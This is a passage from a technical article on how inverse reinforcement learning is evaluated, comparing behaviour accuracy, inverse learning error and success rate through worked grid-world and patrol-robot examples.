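# Evaluating inverse reinforcement learning: behaviour accuracy, reward error and task success when the expert is only partly visible

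## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what could it mean for it to succeed?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function represents the agent's goals by assigning a number to each situation and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer specifies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as a way to learn skills from experts and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Researchers have since applied it to helicopter aerobatics, taxi drivers' routes and robots that must slip past a patrol.

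The observed agent is called the expert, and the agent or algorithm that observes it is called the learner. The expert need not be skilled. A robot that drives up and down the same corridor all day is the expert if it is the one being observed. Judging whether a learner has succeeded is not straightforward, because many different rewards fit the same behaviour and people want the reward for different purposes.

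### A task on nine squares

A robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid of squares. Its charging station is in the top-right corner, and the middle square is muddy. The usual model for a task like this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The states are the nine squares. The actions are the four moves and staying put. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each square after each action. Here every move works, though on a slippery floor "right" might work nine times in ten. The reward function gives a reward of 1 on arrival at the station, where the run ends, and −0.5 for each step spent in the mud. The discount factor, here 0.9, multiplies a reward once for every step the robot has to wait for it.

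A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. One policy sends the robot along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand side. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected discounted sum of future rewards. Under this policy the square just below the station has a value of 0.9, and the starting corner, four steps away, has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A policy that cuts through the middle also needs four steps, but it enters the mud after two of them, so its value at the start is 0.66 − 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.25. The edge route is optimal: no other policy has a higher value. (The route up the left side and along the top does equally well.)

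Real tasks differ mostly in their size and in how much chance they involve. In an exercise from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), readers fly a drone across a 20-by-20 grid past a storm. The storm may push the drone in a random direction at any moment, and does so more often near its centre. The model still has the same five parts.

### Taking the reward away

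In the inverse problem, the learner is given the squares, the actions, the effect of each move, the discount factor and a record of the robot's trip round the edge, but not the reward. It has to find a reward under which that trip is optimal. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the general problem in the same way, as determining the reward that best explains a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), given an MDP without its reward. The definition also assumes that the learner observes every trajectory perfectly. That assumption fails for a robot that spies on a patrol from one doorway, since it sees the patrollers only while they are in front of it.

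With nine squares and five actions, a completely free reward function would have 45 unknown numbers. Most learners therefore assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features:

R(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … + wₖφₖ(s,a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. The robot needs only two features, one that equals 1 at the station and one that equals 1 in the mud, and the true weights are 1 and −0.5. The learner now has only two numbers to find, but if the true reward also penalised sharp turns, no choice of weights on these two features could express that.

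A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of each feature over a run. When the reward is linear, the policy's value is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight. The edge route has feature expectations of 0.66 for the station and 0 for the mud. The muddy route has 0.66 and 0.81, and 1 × 0.66 − 0.5 × 0.81 gives its value of 0.25. A learner can estimate these expectations for the expert by averaging over the expert's demonstrations, without knowing the weights.

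The demonstrated trip does not determine the weights. If both weights are zero, every route earns nothing, so the edge route is optimal, but so are driving in circles and never moving. The all-zero reward therefore satisfies the problem as stated but gives no information about the robot. Many other rewards also fit. In this example, any weight of zero or more on the station, combined with any weight of zero or less on the mud, makes the demonstrated trip optimal. That range includes a robot indifferent to mud and one that hates mud a hundred times more than it likes charging, and watching the same trip again does not distinguish them. Ambiguity also arises because some changes to a reward leave the best policies unchanged in any MDP. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed because the data do not determine a single answer.

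Every IRL method therefore needs an extra principle for choosing among the candidate rewards. Ng and Russell proposed preferring a reward under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but the demonstrations don't justify the preference for a wide margin.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the most influential alternative, which assigns probabilities to whole paths. Many distributions over paths reproduce the expert's feature totals, and the method selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that favours no path more than matching those totals requires. In that distribution the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely and better paths are exponentially more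 likely. Suppose the robot makes ten trips, always by one of the six shortest routes, and crosses the mud once. Two of the six routes are clean and four are muddy. The clean routes must share a probability of 0.9 and the muddy ones 0.1, so each clean route has probability 0.45 and each muddy one 0.025. A clean route is thus 18 times as likely as a muddy one, and the weight on mud is −ln 18, about −2.9. This rules out the zero reward, which would make all six routes equally likely and put the robot in the mud on two trips out of three.

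Two details of this calculation carry over to real uses. The station's weight cancels because all six routes end there, so the demonstrations still don't determine it. The fitted mud weight of −2.9 is also far from the −0.5 in the robot's actual reward, because the method infers the size of a weight from how consistently the expert behaves. If the robot had never touched the mud, the fitted weight would have tended to minus infinity. The 2008 method is exact when the outcome of each move is certain and approximate otherwise. Maximum causal entropy IRL, its successor for uncertain outcomes, was the most popular formulation of IRL by 2022, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

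### Imitating, predicting, recovering

When the data fit more than one reward function, whether IRL can succeed depends on what the reward will be used for.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can do the expert's job without knowing the true reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the difference in value between two policies equals the weights multiplied by the difference in their feature expectations. If the weights are bounded in size by 1 and the learner's feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the expert's, the learner's value is within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are. Their algorithm keeps a growing list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those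 weights and adds it to the list. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the weights it finds may be quite wrong.

The test that fits this aim is the value of the learner's policy under the true reward. Abbeel and Ng used it on a grid of 128 by 128 cells and reported the learner's performance as a fraction of the expert's. They could compute this score because they had generated the reward themselves, at random. A stricter test counts how often the learner picks the same action as the expert. On the nine squares, a learner that goes up the left side and along the top differs from the expert on its first move, yet it reaches the station just as soon and just as clean.

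That learner is useless to someone who wants to know where the robot will be in two steps' time. It expects the robot in the top-left corner while the robot is in the bottom-right. To predict behaviour, a learner has to match the expert's actual choices, including those that make no difference to the expert. Predictions can also be scored without knowing the true reward. In their main experiment, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving, and modelled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments as its states. No one could write down the drivers' real reward, so the researchers fitted reward weights on a fifth of the usable trips and tried to predict the other 7,403 from origin and destination alone.

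The maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4 per cent for a model that always chose the fastest route. It matched at least nine tenths of the driver's route on 53.0 per cent of trips, against 43.1 per cent. Another score, the average log probability that a model gave to the drivers' actual paths, rewards appropriate uncertainty, but it could not be applied to the fastest-route model, which does not produce probabilities. The gains in route matching are modest, given how crude the fastest-route model is, and they are little evidence that the learned weights are the drivers' own, because quite different weights can favour the same route. Predictive accuracy also depends on what is being predicted. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used taxi data to infer the driver's next turn, the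 route to a known destination, and the destination of a trip still under way.

Sometimes the learner predicts the expert's behaviour in order to complete a different task. In *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018) worked with a robot that watches a patrol from a fixed vantage point and must then reach a goal without the patrollers spotting it. The natural score is the share of runs in which it succeeds. That score depends on how accurately the robot predicts the patrollers' movements, and also on how well and how quickly it plans around them.

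The last and most ambitious aim is to recover the expert's reward and use it somewhere else. Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument that a small change in the environment can make a copied policy unusable, whereas the reward still describes the agent's goal. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If the robot has learned that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan its own route even through junctions the expert never visited, where a robot that had only copied the expert's turns would have no turn to copy.

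The argument holds only if the learner has recovered the right reward, or one close enough. If crates block the top-left and bottom-right squares, every route to the station leads through the mud. Under the true weights, the crossing is still worth 0.25, which is better than the 0 for staying put. A learner that had settled on weights of 1 and −1 would value the crossing at 0.66 − 0.81, or −0.15, and would never leave its corner. A copied policy would also fail, by driving into a crate, and would lose the same amount. On the open floor, however, the weights of 1 and −1 led to the same actions as the true ones from every square, so no test of the resulting behaviour there could have exposed the error. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* similarly criticises the common practice of judging a learned reward by training a policy on it and observing how the policy performs, because the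 result holds only for the test environment and the reward may encourage very different behaviour in a slightly different one.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) generated small random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, which shared a reward but differed in their transition probabilities. Various learners watched 100 expert trajectories and were then scored by their worst loss of value across 1,000 unseen environments. When the training environments were all about equally unlike one another, an IRL learner that had watched the expert in only one of them lost 0.18, while copying the expert's actions from one environment lost 0.15. The learned reward therefore transferred slightly worse than the policy it was meant to improve on. An IRL learner that cycled through ten training environments lost about 0.03, and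 choosing the environments strategically reduced the loss only a little further. The environments were tiny and had known features, but the pattern is what one would expect, because a single environment leaves part of the reward undetermined and a new environment may depend on exactly that part.

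## What do behaviour accuracy, inverse learning error and success rate measure?

Studies in which a robot spies on a patrol usually report three scores. Learned behaviour accuracy (LBA) compares the learner's actions with the expert's, inverse learning error (ILE) compares the value of their policies, and the success rate is how often the learner completes its own task. The definitions of LBA and ILE vary, so two figures with the same label are not always comparable.

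### Matching actions

Bogert and Doshi (2014), in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*, set up the patrol task that later studies reused. Two robots patrol a hallway while a third, the learner, watches part of it from a doorway. The learner infers a reward for each patroller and computes the best policy for that reward. LBA is the share of all states in which the learned policies prescribe the actions that both patrollers would actually take. A state where the patrollers meet and have to get round each other counts instead if the learner correctly predicts how they do so. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2019), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion*, kept this definition without the rule for encounters.

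The score is strict because the learner must be right about both patrollers in a state. If it is right about each patroller in 90 per cent of states and its mistakes about the two are independent, its LBA is 81 per cent. In the 2019 study each patroller had four possible actions, so picking actions at random would give an LBA of about 6 per cent, far below a score of 50 per cent.

"All states" includes the ones hidden from the learner and the ones the patrollers hardly ever enter. To compute LBA, an experimenter needs the expert's complete policy, not just recordings of its trips. The policy is easy to get in a simulation, because the experimenter programmed the patrollers. Computing LBA does not require the true reward.

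The 2018 preprint by Arora and colleagues words the definition differently, as the percentage of overlap between the learned policy's actions and the demonstrated policy's. That could cover all states or only those in the demonstrations. The survey by Arora and Doshi uses the narrower reading and counts matches among the demonstrated state-action pairs. The choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a task has 100 states, the demonstrations cover 30 of them, and the learner matches the expert in 27 of those and in 35 of the other 70. Its accuracy is 90 per cent on the demonstrated states and 62 per cent on all states. The gap matters most under occlusion, because the narrower count leaves out the states where the learner had no demonstrations to learn from. The 2018 and 2019 papers describe largely the same experiments, so the difference between them is probably only in wording.

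Arora and Doshi object that a single wrong action can ruin a whole task yet barely lower behaviour accuracy. Each patroller in the 2019 study had 124 states, so one mistake lowers the score by less than one percentage point, whether it occurs in a corner the patroller never visits or at the spot where the patroller turns round.

Arora and colleagues also used a relative version, which divides the drop in LBA under occlusion by the LBA with a full view. They needed it to compare their method with an online form of GAIL, an imitation method that learns a policy directly, because online GAIL's LBA never rose above 52 per cent even with a full view. The relative score isolates the effect of occlusion, but it can make a learner that performs poorly even with a full view look robust.

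### Adding up lost value

Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, defined ILE as

ILE = ‖V^πE − V^πL‖₁ = Σₛ |V^πE(s) − V^πL(s)|

Here πE is the expert's policy and πL is the policy that is optimal under the learned reward. The L1 norm, ‖·‖₁, adds up the absolute differences over all states. Both value functions use the true reward and the expert's own transition probabilities. The learned reward is used only to find πL.

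For example, a corridor has three squares, with a charging station just beyond the third. Reaching the station earns 1 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.9. The expert drives towards the station from every square, so the squares are worth 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9 under its policy. The learner's policy matches the expert's in the first and third squares but stays put in the second. The third square is still worth 0.9, but the first two are worth 0 because a learner starting in either one never gets past the second. The ILE is the sum of the differences in value, 0.729 + 0.81 + 0 = 1.539. The LBA is two thirds because the policies agree in two of the three squares.

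One wrong action lowers the value of two squares, because the route from the first square runs through the second. If the learner had stayed put in the first square instead, the LBA would still be two thirds but the ILE would be only 0.729. Bogert and colleagues considered this sensitivity an advantage of ILE, because it gives more weight to mistakes in high-value states.

An ILE of 1.539 is hard to interpret by itself, because it would be 15.39 if the reward for charging were 10, and a longer corridor would add more terms to the sum. Arora and colleagues therefore divided ILE by the L1 norm of the expert's value function, which is 2.439 in the corridor. The normalised ILE is 0.63, so the learner loses 63 per cent of the value the expert obtains, summed over the three squares.

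Normalising the ILE removes its dependence on the reward's scale but makes it depend on the reward's zero point. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to the reward for every action raises every value by 100 and leaves the differences between policies unchanged. A state that was worth 40 under the expert's policy and 20 under the learner's is now worth 140 and 120. The loss is still 20, but it falls from 50 to 14 per cent of the expert's value. In the 2019 patrol task no reward was negative, which kept the normalised ILE between 0 and 100 per cent. With negative rewards, it can exceed 100 per cent. It also becomes unstable when the expert's value is close to zero. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026), which concerns ordinary reinforcement learning, adds a small constant to the denominator of a similar score.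 This prevents division by zero, but the choice of zero point remains arbitrary.

ILE developed from a measure computed only at the start of a run. In the patrol studies the learner has the limited view, but Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, studied experts that cannot fully see their own situation. These experts act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state they might be in. Choi and Kim took the difference between the two policies' values at the initial belief. Recent work mostly scores runs from their starting states too. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines regret as the expected loss of value over the starting states. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) trains a policy on the learned reward and reports its average return over 100 test episodes, without subtracting the expert's.

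For the learner that stops in the middle of the corridor, the variants give quite different numbers:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ILE (Bogert and colleagues) | 0.729 + 0.81 + 0 | 1.539 |
| Normalised ILE (Arora and colleagues, 2019) | 1.539 ÷ 2.439 | 0.63 |
| Loss at the start (Choi and Kim), always starting in the first square | 0.729 − 0 | 0.729 |
| The same, always starting in the third square | 0.9 − 0.9 | 0 |
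| Expected regret, all three starts equally likely | 1.539 ÷ 3 | 0.513 |

A loss measured at the start describes the runs that will actually take place. Summing the loss over all states also includes starting points that may never occur, so the sum is better for detecting likely problems if someone later starts the robot somewhere else.

All these measures require a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, under the learned reward. A computer can find one quickly for small grids. When the trained policy is far from optimal, a large loss may reflect poor training as much as a poor reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rejects this kind of score for its own tasks, where training any policy is resource-intensive and finding an optimal one is intractable. It instead compares how the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories.

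### Which reward does the scoring?

Papers often describe ILE as if it measured the error in the reward. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (Suresh and Doshi, 2021) calls it "inversely proportional to the accuracy of the learned reward function". *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses nearly the same quantity, which it calls expected value difference, and also takes a lower value to mean that the estimated reward better captures the true one.

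ILE measures behaviour rather than reward error. On the nine squares, a learner that doubled the penalty for mud had an ILE of zero as long as the floor was open. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so its ILE depends on which policy the software happens to return. In the corridor it could be anywhere from zero to the full 2.439. Averaging over all the optimal policies, which *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* mentions as an option, would remove that dependence but would still measure behaviour. Choi and Kim had a good reason for comparing values, since they showed with a small problem about a tiger behind a door that the numerically closer of two rewards can produce the worse policy. But that is a reason to measure something other than reward error. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) assesses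 the recovery of rewards separately from the regret in new environments.

The lost value also has to be computed under the true reward. Choi and Kim computed it under the learned reward as well, and the two results differed in a problem called Rock Sample, where a rover moves around a four-by-four map with three rocks. The rover is given the rocks' locations but has only a noisy sensor to tell good rocks from bad. Sampling a good rock gives a reward of 10 and sampling a bad one gives −10. Leaving the map on the right gives 1, while leaving it on any other side, or sampling where there is no rock, gives −100. The learner received the expert's entire policy and searched for a reward under which that policy was optimal. Compared with the expert's policy, the learned policy lost nothing under the learned reward but lost 13.42 under the true reward, almost two thirds of the expert's value of 21.11.

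The loss of 0 was almost guaranteed. The method accepts only rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, and the learned policy is optimal under the same reward by construction, so the two policies must have the same value. The all-zero reward would also have given a loss of 0. Choi and Kim suggest that their rule for choosing among the infinitely many acceptable rewards had picked a bad one. In their four other test problems, the loss was zero under both rewards, so the loss under the learned reward could not have distinguished the one failure from the four successes.

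They also tested Rock Sample using sampled trajectories instead of the full policy. With 1,024 features, one of their three methods produced a policy worth −26.42 under the true reward, a loss of 47.53, or 225 per cent of the expert's value.

ILE is mainly a tool for simulations because calculating it requires the true reward. Arora and colleagues proposed ending learning once a further batch of observations no longer reduces ILE noticeably. They acknowledged that the expert's policy is rarely known in advance, and offered a second stopping rule that uses only the likelihood of the observed behaviour. Suresh and Doshi report ILE for a robot that learned onion sorting from a human, but they do not give the human's true reward weights. ILE for a human expert can only be measured against a reward that the experimenters have assumed.

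### Completing the task

The success rate is the share of runs in which the learner reaches its goal undetected. An experimenter can measure it without knowing the true reward or the expert's policy, so it also works with physical robots.

Success rate depends on much more than inference. Bogert and Doshi's learner watches for a set time, infers the patrollers' policies and simulates both patrollers forward from where it last saw them. It then plans its own route, with a penalty for every place and time at which a patroller would see it, and waits for the best moment to leave. If no departure looks worthwhile, it goes back to watching. A run can fail at any of these steps. It can also fail through bad luck, because each action in the patrollers' model has a 33 per cent chance of going wrong, so even a learner that knew their policies perfectly could not be sure where they would be. A learner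 with a poor model may also get through because both patrollers happen to be facing the other way.

Time limits also affect the success rate. In the 2019 study, a run could time out before the learner had settled on a reward. Arora and colleagues based the limit on the average time needed for watching, learning and two rounds of the patrol. The limit was 1,650 seconds when the learner could see 30 per cent of the states and 110 seconds when it could see all of them. Success rates at different degrees of observability therefore reflect the time limit as well as how much the learner could see.

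A success rate is hard to judge without knowing how often an ignorant learner and a perfectly informed one would succeed. For the ignorant learner, Bogert and Doshi used a robot that ignores everything it has seen and sets off at a random moment. The 2018 preprint by Arora and colleagues used the same baseline, but the 2019 paper describes one that draws random reward weights and computes the patrollers' policies from them. Beating the first baseline shows that observing, predicting and planning together improve the success rate, while beating the second shows more specifically that the learned weights do.

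To find the upper limit on success rate, Bogert and Doshi gave a robot the patrollers' true policies and the way they resolve encounters. This robot's failures come from planning, timing and chance. The learner's success rate never exceeded 60 per cent, but after long observation it matched that of the fully informed robot, so better inference could have added little at that point. The 2019 study has no such upper limit, so its best result, about 65 per cent with a full view, could be close to the highest achievable rate or well below it.

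Success rates also need many runs to estimate precisely. Each point in the 2014 simulations is based on 200 or 400 runs, which gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 7 or 5 percentage points for a rate near 50 per cent. The 2019 trials with physical robots had 50 runs per point and a margin of about 14 points, which is large enough to hide a sizeable difference between two methods.

In sorting tasks, researchers count objects instead of runs. Suresh and Doshi used precision, the share of binned onions that really were blemished, and recall, the share of blemished onions that ended up in the bin. Bogert and colleagues had a robot arm sort 24 balls, half of them soft clay, after learning from recordings that did not reveal the human's grip. Their new method, which had to infer the grip, sorted 23 balls correctly, dropped one and damaged none. Their upper limit, a learner that was given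 the grip, had the same result, so the dropped ball is no evidence against the inference. An older method that ignored the missing information also sorted 23 balls correctly, but it crushed 11 of the 24.

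## Why can a learner choose different actions and lose no value?

Arora and colleagues expected a learner with a high LBA to have a low ILE, but warned in both 2018 and 2019 that a learner with a low ILE need not have a high LBA. An MDP can have several optimal policies, and a learner that follows a different one from the expert loses no value. Two small examples show that either score can be very good while the other is very bad.

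### Two routes to the far corner

A robot moves on an n by n grid with the goal in the bottom-right corner. It can move right or down, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.9. The expert goes right until it meets the wall and then goes down, while the learner goes down first and then right.

From any square, both policies reach the goal in the fewest possible steps. A square d steps from the goal is worth 0.9 to the power d under either policy, so every difference in value is zero and the ILE is zero. The policies agree only where there is a single sensible move. In the last column both go down, and in the bottom row both go right. Each of these lines has n − 1 squares besides the goal, and the whole grid has n² − 1, which gives

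LBA = 2(n − 1) / (n² − 1) = 2 / (n + 1)

The policies agree in 8 of 24 squares, or one third, when n is 5, and in less than a tenth of the squares when n is 20. The LBA keeps falling as the grid grows, while the ILE stays at zero.

Both moves are optimal in the other 16 squares of the five-by-five grid, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, optimal policies. A learner that picked one of them at random would have an average LBA of two thirds. A learner with exactly the right reward can therefore have an LBA anywhere from 33 to 100 per cent, depending on how its software chooses between equally good moves.

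Researchers usually build rewards from a few features, so two routes that collect the same features at the same times have the same value. Exact ties would almost never occur if every state and action had its own arbitrary reward. The patrollers' reward in the 2019 study had six features, but Arora and colleagues gave four of them a weight of zero, so only two affected the reward.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) observed the same split during learning. In their artificial environment, the number of optimal policies roughly doubles with every added state. They compared DAgger, which is trained to copy the expert's actions, with their own algorithm, OVI, which learns a value function and is trained only to match the expert's total reward. OVI closed the reward gap much faster, but its trajectories got no closer to the expert's, while DAgger's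 did. The environment was designed to favour OVI, but the result confirms that a learner can approach the expert's value without behaving any more like the expert.

An alternative route is harmless only if the learner acts well along it. On the grid, the learner leaves the expert's route with its first move and rejoins it only at the goal, so demonstrations from the starting corner would not show what to do on the squares in between. OVI avoids this problem by querying the expert for actions in the states that OVI itself reaches. Viano and colleagues proved that without such queries, a learner that can represent only the expert's value function may need more demonstrations as the number of states grows.

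### One wrong action in a hundred

An LBA of 100 per cent guarantees an ILE of zero because the two policies are identical, but even an LBA of 99 per cent guarantees very little. If the three-square corridor were extended to 100 squares, a learner could match the expert in 99 of them but stay still in the one next to the charging station. It would never reach the station, wherever it started, so every square would be worth 0 under its policy and the normalised ILE would be 100 per cent.

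If the learner instead made its one mistake 50 steps from the station, the normalised ILE would be about 0.6 per cent. If it made the mistake in the first square, the figure would be 0.0003 per cent. The LBA is 99 per cent in all three cases.

A result known as the performance-difference identity explains both the grid and the corridor. For a run that starts in state s₀,

V^πE(s₀) − V^πL(s₀) = Σₛ N(s) × c(s)

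Here N(s) is the expected number of times the learner visits state s, with later visits discounted. The other factor, c(s), is the cost of the learner's action in s:

c(s) = V^πE(s) − Q^πE(s, πL(s))

Q^πE(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the expert's policy. The loss is therefore how much value the expert would give up by letting the learner choose a single action.

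Replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time shows why the identity holds. If the learner chooses the first action and the expert all the rest, the loss is the cost of the learner's action in the starting state. If the learner also chooses the second action, the loss grows by the cost of that action in the next state, multiplied by the discount factor. Once the learner chooses every action, the total loss is the sum of the discounted costs along the learner's path. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a formal proof for any starting state. When the expert is optimal, no cost is negative, so ILE is this sum added up over all starting states.

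In the hundredth square of the corridor, the expert's policy is worth 0.9. Waiting one step and then following that policy is worth 0.81, so waiting once loses 0.09. But the learner waits forever, and its discounted visits to the square add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. It therefore loses 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, the square's entire value. Runs from the other 99 squares also end up there. On the grid, the learner keeps choosing differently from the expert too, but loses no value each time. LBA counts every disagreement once, regardless of how much value it loses or how often the learner reaches that state.

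Because the visits in the identity are the learner's own, an error rate measured along the expert's path can be misleading. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, considered tasks that last T steps and carry a penalty between 0 and 1 per step. If the learner errs on a share ε of the steps it takes itself, and no single error adds more than u to the total penalty, the learner's total exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. If ε is instead the error rate in the states the expert visits, the guarantee weakens to T²ε, and in some tasks the excess does grow with the square of T. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, the first limit is u and the second is 100, the highest total penalty the task allows. The two error rates can be far apart in the corridor, where the expert passes the bad square once in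 its 100-step trip, while a learner that starts in the first square and runs for 1,000 steps spends 901 of them there.

The problem can be worse in continuous control, where an action is a quantity such as a force rather than a choice from a short list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors in this setting can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the controlled system is stable.

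Recent experiments on robot imitation suggest that action accuracy is an informative but unreliable guide to success. *WorldToken* (2026) compared 50 trained policies on a suite of simulated robot tasks. Policies whose actions were closer to the expert's generally succeeded more often, but a smaller error did not guarantee more success. In a separate block-sorting test, a difference of millimetres in the robot's final button press coincided with a different verdict on the run, although the sorting itself was largely intact, much as in the example of the robot that stops one square short of the station. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites an experiment in which one policy's error on held-out demonstrations rose while its success in simulation improved. It also cites a finding that action error predicts success better when measured only on the parts of a demonstration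 that are critical to the task. The identity gives a reason to expect this, since errors in those parts lose more value.

### When the learned reward has ties

On the grid, the actions tied under the true reward. When actions tie under the learned reward, ILE depends on which policy the software returns. This happens even with some learned rewards that are not zero everywhere.

Consider again the nine squares with mud in the middle, where the true weights are 1 for the station and −0.5 for mud. Suppose the learner sees one clean trip and settles on weights of 1 and 0. The demonstrated trip is optimal under this reward, but so are the short cuts through the mud. The ILE then depends on how the software chooses between tied moves:

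| Choice between tied moves | ILE |
|---|---|
| Avoid the mud | 0 |
| Take the first on the list, with "up" before "right" | 0.45 |
| Choose at random (average) | 0.65 |
| Enter the mud whenever possible | 1.305 |

With "up" first on the list, the robot enters the mud only when it starts directly below the mud, and loses 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. In the worst case, it also loses 0.45 from the square to the left of the mud and 0.405 from the starting corner. The learned reward is the same in every row. Rounding errors can add to the problem by turning an exact tie into an arbitrary preference.

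An experimenter can remove this dependence on tie-breaking by reporting the best-case and worst-case ILE. Each requires solving the MDP again, allowing only the actions that are optimal under the learned reward. Choosing among these actions to maximise the true reward gives the best case, and choosing to minimise it gives the worst. Tie-breaking does not affect the ILE if the two values are equal, but otherwise a single ILE depends on how the software breaks ties as well as on the learned reward.

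A worst-case ILE of zero corresponds to exact value alignment, a term from *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020). Every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward must also be optimal under the human's. For rewards built from shared features, the paper showed that it is enough for the robot's weights to rank every truly optimal action strictly above every worse one in every state. On the nine squares, this means a station weight above zero and a mud weight below zero. The demonstrated trip also allowed weights of exactly zero, which leave the robot free to drive through the mud or never set off. The two clean routes still tie, but the robot loses no value by taking either because both are optimal under the true reward.

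A best-case score is much easier to do well on. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, measured the shortfall between the total learned reward from the truly optimal behaviour and the highest total possible. On a 20-by-20 grid with hidden short cuts, their method's average shortfall fell from 0.428 with one imperfect demonstrator to 0.002 with twenty, each knowing one more short cut than the last. But a constant reward would have scored a perfect 0, since it makes all behaviour equally good. Kim and colleagues guarded against a solver returning such a reward by choosing the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy.

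Their second experiment, on arithmetic problems for a language model, used a test that is harder for a constant reward to pass. It measured how often the learned model ranked a correct response above a nearly correct one. A constant reward would score 0.5, their method averaged 0.702 and a maximum-entropy baseline averaged 0.323. The worst case is the safer of the two kinds of score to report for a reward that other people will use, because their software may break ties differently.

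### Repairing the accuracy score

LBA can be changed simply, by counting any truly optimal action as correct, whether or not the expert would have chosen it. Brown and colleagues used this rule in a test that checks a robot's actions in selected states. Under this rule, the learner on the five-by-five grid would score 100 per cent. The learner in the corridor would still score 99 per cent, because staying put in the last square is its only wrong answer in a hundred.

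The rule is also sensitive to tiny differences in reward. Suppose that each step to the right earned an extra millionth. Because of discounting, it is better to collect these rewards early, so going right first would become the only optimal policy. The learner's score would drop from 100 to 33 per cent, although it would lose almost no value. Accepting any action whose value is within some tolerance of the best action's avoids this. The tolerance has to be small in long tasks because, by the identity, the total loss can reach the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. That is 10 times the tolerance when γ is 0.9 and 100 times when it is 0.99.

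Brown and colleagues also tried asking only about critical states, where the best action is better than the average action by more than a chosen threshold. In their grid tests, this took significantly more questions than their other methods, and many of the questions were redundant. It also worked well only with a carefully tuned threshold. If the robot's policy involves chance, no test based on actions alone can be conclusive, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same state.

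Another remedy is to weight each state by how often someone visits it, so a corner that no one enters counts less than a busy junction. The result depends on whose visits are counted. The table shows the different scores for the five-by-five grid and the 100-square corridor. Visits and trips start in the square farthest from the goal, and the learner in the corridor runs for 1,000 steps.

| Score | Grid | Corridor |
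|---|---|---|
| LBA | 33% | 99% |
| Share of states with an optimal action | 100% | 99% |
| Agreement, weighted by the expert's visits | 50% | 99% |
| Agreement, weighted by the learner's visits | 50% | 10% |
| Share of trips identical to the expert's | 0% | 0% |
| Normalised ILE | 0% | 100% |

Weighting accuracy by the learner's visits reveals the failure in the corridor but still penalises a harmless choice on the grid. Accepting any optimal action avoids that penalty but misses the corridor failure. One could combine the two by weighting each state by the learner's discounted visits and scoring each action by the value it loses, rather than as right or wrong. This gives the right-hand side of the performance-difference identity. An accuracy score that fully accounts for ties and the consequences of errors therefore equals the lost value, and computing it also requires the true reward.

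A third remedy changes the policies instead of the score. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the soft policies used in maximum-entropy methods. These add a bonus for randomness, multiplied by a number β, to the reward. For any given reward and any β above zero, exactly one policy is optimal:

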